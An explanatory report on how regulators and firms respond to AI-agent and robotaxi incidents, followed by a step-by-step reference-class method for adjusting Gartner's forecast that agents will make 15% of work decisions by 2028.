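### What happens after an accident

Every car in a robotaxi service runs the same software, so a fault in it affects the whole fleet. Regulators can restrict a service quickly, as California did when it barred Waymo from the state's freeways in November 2026. California can act quickly because it licenses the service and requires companies to report their rides and collisions.

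Most AI agents, such as those that edit spreadsheets or write code, don't need a licence, so regulators have none to suspend. If an agent deletes a customer's files, the firm responsible for it may be the only one that knows why they disappeared. In payments and medicine, however, banks and hospitals already answer to supervisors who can order them to stop. Companies can also hold back on their own, as Meta did when it abandoned its plan to reorganise around AI.

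A company can also respond to an incident without withdrawing the agent. The day after a wrong payment, it can require a person to approve every transfer above a certain size and still keep much of the benefit. Waymo, by contrast, cannot put drivers back into thousands of cars overnight. Incidents may therefore reduce how much agents do alone before they reduce how many firms use them, and a survey that counts the firms using agents would not show the change.

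Light regulation should let agents spread faster at first, but it could make a later reaction broader. California's restriction applies to one company on one type of road. Many agents in different industries run on the same few AI models, so one serious accident could affect all of them. Christiano told Patel that risk assessment and governance are probably not mature enough to notice when things start to go wrong and respond properly. Wells reports that Christiano hopes governments will slow AI development as a whole. A general slowdown would delay better agents for drafting as well as for payments, though firms could keep using the ones they already have.

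## Adjusting a forecast of agent deployment, step by step

On 21 October 2024 Gartner (2024) predicted that by 2028 AI agents would make at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions autonomously, up from 0% in 2024. Someone who runs a claims department and reads that sentence has to decide how seriously to take 2028. Adjusting the forecast takes eight steps:

1. Restate it so that someone else could check it.
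2. Name its stage (demonstration, product or adoption).
3. Note the speaker's stake.
4. Choose the past forecasts to compare it with, called reference classes, and give each class a weight.
5. Apply a stretch factor and a spread.
6. Correct the result by how forecasts about agents have gone so far.
7. List early signs that would change the estimate.
8. Log it for scoring.

Steps 4 and 5 come from the planning of roads and railways. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013), by the planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg, describes the method as moving a forecaster's best guess towards the average outcome of similar past projects, and widening the forecaster's range towards the range of their outcomes.

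### Restating the forecast

Gartner's sentence does not define "decision". As with lines of code, an agent can raise its share by adding work. If a clerk makes 50 decisions a day and an agent starts filing ten incoming emails into folders, the agent makes 17% of the decisions, but the clerk still makes all 50. A stricter reading would count only decisions that people used to make. One workable rule would count the forecast as correct if, by 31 December 2028, a representative survey of workers finds that agents make 15% of the decisions people in the same jobs made in 2024, with nobody approving them first.

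The rule also has to name who is surveyed, because the answer depends heavily on it. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 18% of US firms had adopted AI at the end of 2025, but that 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had. The two figures differ because most firms are small, while most people work for large ones. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that 55.9% of the US businesses in one payment company's sample bought an AI product in September 2026, but none of these measures counts decisions.

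Gartner (2025) surveyed 360 managers of business software in May and June 2025, and the results show how much the word "autonomously" matters. Three-quarters were piloting or deploying some form of agent, or had already done so, but only 15% were considering, piloting or deploying agents that need no human oversight. If only those managers' organisations had gone ahead, agents would have had to make every decision in them to reach 15% of decisions overall.

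The forecast is therefore about large-scale adoption, the stage at which earlier forecasts did worst. Gartner has a moderate stake, like other research firms, and it isn't simply promoting agents. Gartner (2025) repeated the 15% forecast in a June press release, in which it also called most agent projects hype-driven experiments and estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies claiming to sell agents really did.

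### The formula

Let *L* be the lead time, *s* the typical stretch factor in a reference class, and σ (sigma) the spread of the stretch factors around it. The chance that the event has happened by time *t*, counted from the day of the forecast, is

P(t) = Φ((ln(t/L) − ln s) / σ)

Φ is the normal cumulative distribution, which gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. A spreadsheet can calculate it. The formula uses logarithms because stretch factors multiply. On a log scale, an event that takes half as long as promised is as far from on time as one that takes twice as long. With σ = 0.6, about two-thirds of forecasts have stretch factors within a factor of 1.8 of the typical one.

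Suppose *s* = 1.5 and σ = 0.6. On the promised date, *t* equals *L*, so ln(t/L) is zero and the formula gives Φ(−0.41 ÷ 0.6), or 25%. The chance reaches 50% at 1.5 times the lead time and 80% at 2.5 times. If we give equal weight to a second class of forecasts with *s* = 0.8, whose chance on the promised date is about 65%, the average is about 45%.

These inputs are not equally well founded:

- The 1.5 comes from scored cases, chiefly Christiano's bet on ten cities and *AI 2027*. It may be too kind to sellers, since the carmakers' unmet promises start at 1.7.
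- The 0.8 rests on a handful of forecasts about agents, most of them about capability, and their scores are scattered. It is illustrative.
- The 0.6 is an assumption, because too few of the scored forecasts have resolved to measure a spread.
- The weights are a judgement.

As a check on the spread, the formula with *s* = 1 and σ = 0.6 puts 39% of events within 30% of the lead time on either side of the forecast date. This matches the success rate Fye and colleagues found for forecasts up to ten years ahead.

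A single expert's range is usually a poor substitute for this spread. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that roughly half of the variation in forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and the other half from disagreement between experts. One expert's range therefore leaves out about half the variance. If that range implied a σ of 0.42, adding the disagreement would raise σ to about 0.6.

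### Choosing classes and weights

In November 2015, Gartner forecast 20.8 billion connected things within five years. IoT Analytics' count took ten years to reach that number, so the stretch factor is about 2. If Gartner counted about 1.5 times as many things as IoT Analytics, as its 2019 figure suggests, its total reached 20.8 billion in late 2022 and the factor is 1.4. Either way, Gartner fits the slow class, with *s* between 1.4 and 2.

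It is less clear how much weight agents' own record should get. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) notes that a reference class is harder to find when a project depends on new technology, which is a reason to use more than one. Forecasts about what AI can do have often been too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that respondents in a large forecasting tournament on existential risk, especially superforecasters, underestimated progress on AI tests. Epoch AI reports that the 421 people in the AI Digest's survey were almost exactly right about two benchmarks for 2025 but expected a top score of 62% on a test of hacking skills, where the best model scored 82%.

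Forecasts about use have a more mixed record. Allen found that about 9% of US firms planned at the start of 2025 to be using AI within six months, and that actual use at the end of June matched those plans. A later forecast did less well. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, and that adoption was expected to reach 22% within six months. Up to early May it stayed between 17% and 20%, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). McKinsey's surveys show a clearer error. In *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui (2026) report that the share of respondents who had expected AI to shrink their workforce over the past year was about double the share who now say it did.

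The 15% forecast is about use, specifically unsupervised use, so the fast class should probably get about a quarter of the weight and the slow class the rest. Another reader could defend giving the fast class anywhere from zero to half.

The past forecasts used for comparison should also have lead times similar to that of the forecast being adjusted. *Emerge of scaling in project schedules* (2023) argues that nobody has justified dividing a project's delay by its planned duration, which is the same division that produces a stretch factor. If delays do not grow in proportion to the plan, a factor taken from three-month forecasts will be badly misleading for a four-year one. Gartner's lead time is 50 months, so the comparison should rely mainly on promises made three to seven years ahead.

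#### Rescaling a forecast by its own progress

A forecast can be corrected more directly if it includes a series of dated milestones. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses the score of *AI 2027* so far to rescale the rest of the scenario. AI would take over coding at the leading company in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace, or in early 2028 at 60%.

In the same update, the forecasters adjust for what their model leaves out. Brendan Halstead thought the model was too confident, so he lowered the chance of reaching that milestone by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. Eli Lifland had made a similar correction to the model behind *AI 2027*. The model's output was December 2028, but he chose a median of 2030, which he now thinks looks more accurate.

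Gartner's agent forecasts are only starting to come due, so there is no pace to rescale by yet.

### What the adjustment gives for 2028

The formula describes the chances as they looked in October 2024, but 25 of the 50 months have gone. The event has almost certainly not happened on the strict rule. Gartner (2026) found early this year that only 22% of organisations had scaled AI of any kind across several business units. The chance for the end of 2028, given that the event has not happened by now, is

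(P(end of 2028) − P(now)) ÷ (1 − P(now))

For the slow class this is (25.0% − 3.5%) ÷ 96.5%, or 22%. For the fast class it is (64.5% − 22.3%) ÷ 77.7%, or 54%. An event in the fast class would be more likely to have happened already, so the fact that it hasn't lowers that class's weight from 25% to 21%. The combined probability is 29%.

The table shows how the answer changes with each choice, with σ = 0.6 unless stated.

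| Choice | Chance by the end of 2028 | Even chance reached |
|---|---|---|
| Slow class only, *s* = 1.5 | 22% | Spring 2031 |
| Slow class only, *s* = 2 | 11% | Spring 2033 |
| Slow class only, *s* = 1.5, σ = 0.4 | 15% | Early 2031 |
| Slow class only, *s* = 1.5, σ = 0.9 | 24% | Late 2031 |
| A quarter of the weight on the fast class | 29% | Summer 2030 |
| Half the weight on the fast class | 37% | End of 2029 |
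| Slow class only, *s* = 1.5, "by 2028" read as before 2028 begins | 36% | End of 2029 |

In the last row, reading Gartner's deadline as the start of the year makes the event more likely by the end of 2028, even though that deadline is stricter. It implies that Gartner expected a shorter wait, and one and a half times a shorter wait ends sooner. Reading the deadline as the end of the year gives the forecast more time to come true when it is scored, but produces a later adjusted date. Gartner probably meant the end of the year. In August 2025, Gartner (2025) forecast that 40% of business applications would include agents for specific tasks "by 2026", up from less than 5% in 2025. That much growth would have been implausible in the four months before the start of 2026.

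Another way to adjust the forecast is to keep the date and lower the number. Gartner's two device forecasts made four to five years ahead were 1.7 to 1.8 times too high. If this one is too high by the same factor, agents will be making about 8% or 9% of decisions at the end of 2028. This may be the more useful estimate for the manager of the claims department, since 8% of decisions could still include most of the small claims.

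### Early signs

A sign is worth listing only if the reader can say in advance which way it would move the estimate. For this forecast, four are easy to follow:

- Gartner's forecast for business applications is due at the end of this month. It concerns products, so a hit would only show that the software is available, but a clear miss would count strongly against the 15%.
- A repeat of Gartner's question about fully autonomous agents would show whether the 15% who were at least considering them has grown.
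- Tinkoff and colleagues found that 40% of respondents from organisations with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up agents, compared with 27% a year earlier, while smaller organisations stayed at 22%. Growth among the smaller ones would favour the fast class.
- The Census Bureau publishes its share of firms using AI every two weeks. Another year below 20% would favour the slow class.

Lifland and Kokotajlo track different indicators, including company revenue and studies of how much AI speeds up programmers, because they are forecasting AI research, not office work.

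One sign should rarely change the estimate much. Suppose a new survey result is twice as likely if the fast class is right as if the slow class is. The odds on the fast class go from 1:3 to 2:3, so its weight rises from the starting 25% to 40%, and the chance for the end of 2028 goes from 29% to 33%.

A forecaster's own revisions are another, weaker sign. Within about three months, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

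### Logging the forecast

The log entry needs the usual fields, the inputs to the formula and today's estimate of 29%. That estimate will have a Brier score of 0.50 if the event happens by the end of 2028 and 0.08 if it doesn't.

The grading rule should also cover partial hits. The State of AI Report, an annual review that publicly grades its own predictions, has graded 69 of them since 2018: 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Its success rate is 48% if partial hits count for nothing and 57% if they count as half.

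Scoring early helps find gaps in the rules in time to fix them for the next forecast. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Ajeya Cotra reviewed ten forecasts five months before they were due. Cotra had thought that one of them, that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal, had clearly failed, but found the case more ambiguous on checking.

### Other forecasts that are not yet due

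The same steps give quite different results for other live forecasts, mostly because of their resolution rules.

In June 2025, Gartner forecast that 33% of business software applications would include agentic AI by 2028. Two months later, it forecast that 40% would include task-specific agents by 2026. These forecasts seem to conflict, but both can be right if task-specific agents are much simpler than agentic AI. Treating them as one forecast would imply that Gartner moved its expected date about two years earlier over the summer.

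In March 2025 Gartner (2025) forecast that by 2029 agents would resolve 80% of common customer service issues without human intervention. This is much easier to check than the share of work decisions made by agents, because a help desk can record who closed each case. The rule for checking the forecast still has to define which issues are common and whether a case counts as resolved if the customer gave up. Customer service agents fall in the middle of the range between drafting and driving, so the slow class probably deserves less weight here than it does for work decisions in general.

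Gartner also forecasts that at least 80% of governments will deploy agents to automate routine decisions by 2028 (Gartner (2026)). Despite the higher percentage, this may be far easier to meet than the forecast of 15% of decisions, because on a loose reading a government counts if one office deploys one agent. Gartner's September prediction of more than 10 billion autonomous agents by the end of 2030 (Gartner (2026)) has the same counting problem as Salesforce's figure of one billion.

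Since their August update, the AI Futures group's forecasts of automated coding have described what would happen if development went as fast as is technically feasible. If governments or companies slow development, the predicted dates can pass without the forecasts having been wrong, so anyone who wants an unconditional forecast has to factor in the chance of a slowdown.

### How the procedure goes wrong

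The discount was derived from forecasts that a technology would spread, so it gives no basis for adjusting forecasts that one will disappoint. In June 2025, for example, Gartner also forecast that companies would cancel over 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027. A reader used to adding half to Gartner's lead times would move this to the spring of 2029, which would make agents look more successful by delaying their failures. The discount also doesn't apply to the prediction by Gartner (2026) that 30% of employees replaced by AI will be rehired by 2029.

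Double discounting, or correcting twice for the same delay, is harder to notice. If a vendor promises something in three years and an analyst has already stretched this to four and a half, a reader who stretches it again by the same factor of 1.5 gets six years and nine months, or 2.25 times the original. Noting a speaker's stake in a forecast includes asking whether they have already allowed for delays.

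Discounting a capability forecast as if it were an adoption forecast can make it less accurate. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave an even chance that by 2030 AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person eight hours. The median superforecaster chose 2028, and the public chose 2037. Models had reached three hours at that success rate by April 2026. If this 80% horizon has since doubled every 3.6 months, as METR estimates for the 50% horizon, it passed eight hours around September. METR's change of tasks makes this hard to confirm, but the experts' date was probably already years too late, and stretching their timeline by a factor of 1.5 would have pushed it into the 2030s.

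Leaving out unresolved cases makes the slow class look faster than it is. In the invented example of five forecasts, including them raised the stretch factor from 1.5 to 2. The same increase for the slow class cuts the chance for 2028 from 22% to 11%.

Readers also tend to assume that a late forecast will never come true. If we use only the slow class, Gartner's forecast probably fails in 2028 but still has about an 80% chance of coming true by 2035. The formula has the opposite problem. It assumes that every event happens eventually, but some promised events, such as Ford's driverless car, don't. Allowing a 20% chance that agents never reach 15% of decisions lowers the estimate for 2028 from 29% to 23%.

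Finally, someone who knows the case well will want to adjust the forecast for its particular features. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) warns that such adjustments can bring back the bias the method was meant to remove, and that only strong evidence justifies them. Agents' own record should therefore enter the calculation only once. A reader who has already given the fast class extra weight because agents are improving quickly would count that fact twice by also moving the final date earlier.

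### Planning for the early end of the range

The forecast gives an even chance by the summer of 2030, but some organizations should be ready sooner. A bank's security team, for example, has to build logs, spending limits and a way to shut agents off before agents make many decisions unattended. Having these safeguards ready a year too early wastes a year of running costs, but having them a year too late may cost the bank a great deal more.

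Call the cost of each year too early *a* and the cost of each year too late *b*. Moving the planned date back by a day saves a day of *a* if agents arrive after it and adds a day of *b* if they arrive before it. The two balance on the date when the chance that agents have arrived is

a ÷ (a + b)

If being late costs a company nine times as much as being early, it should act when the chance of deployment reaches 10%. The estimate that gives a quarter of the weight to the fast class puts that date in September 2027. On the same estimate, a company for which both errors cost the same should act in the summer of 2030, when the chance reaches 50%. One that would lose three times as much by being early, perhaps because it would have to hire a large sales team for a market that did not yet exist, should wait until about 2033.

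The spread matters more to the security team than to anyone else. For the slow class alone, raising σ from 0.4 to 0.9 moves the 50% date later but the 10% date earlier, from August 2028 to October 2027. A planner who picks a narrow range because it looks more precise will lose about ten months of warning.

The team also has to subtract preparation time from the date. If the safeguards take two years to build, the team should have started in September 2025, and the best it can do now is to start immediately and limit what agents may do until they are ready. Gartner applies the same reasoning to quantum computers in its 2024 list of trends. It expects them to make most conventional public-key encryption unsafe by 2029, and advises organisations to allow a longer lead time because changing encryption methods is slow.

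The planning date should not go in the forecast log. A team that prepares for September 2027 still gives the event only a 10% chance of happening by that date, so its forecast was not wrong if the event has not happened by then.
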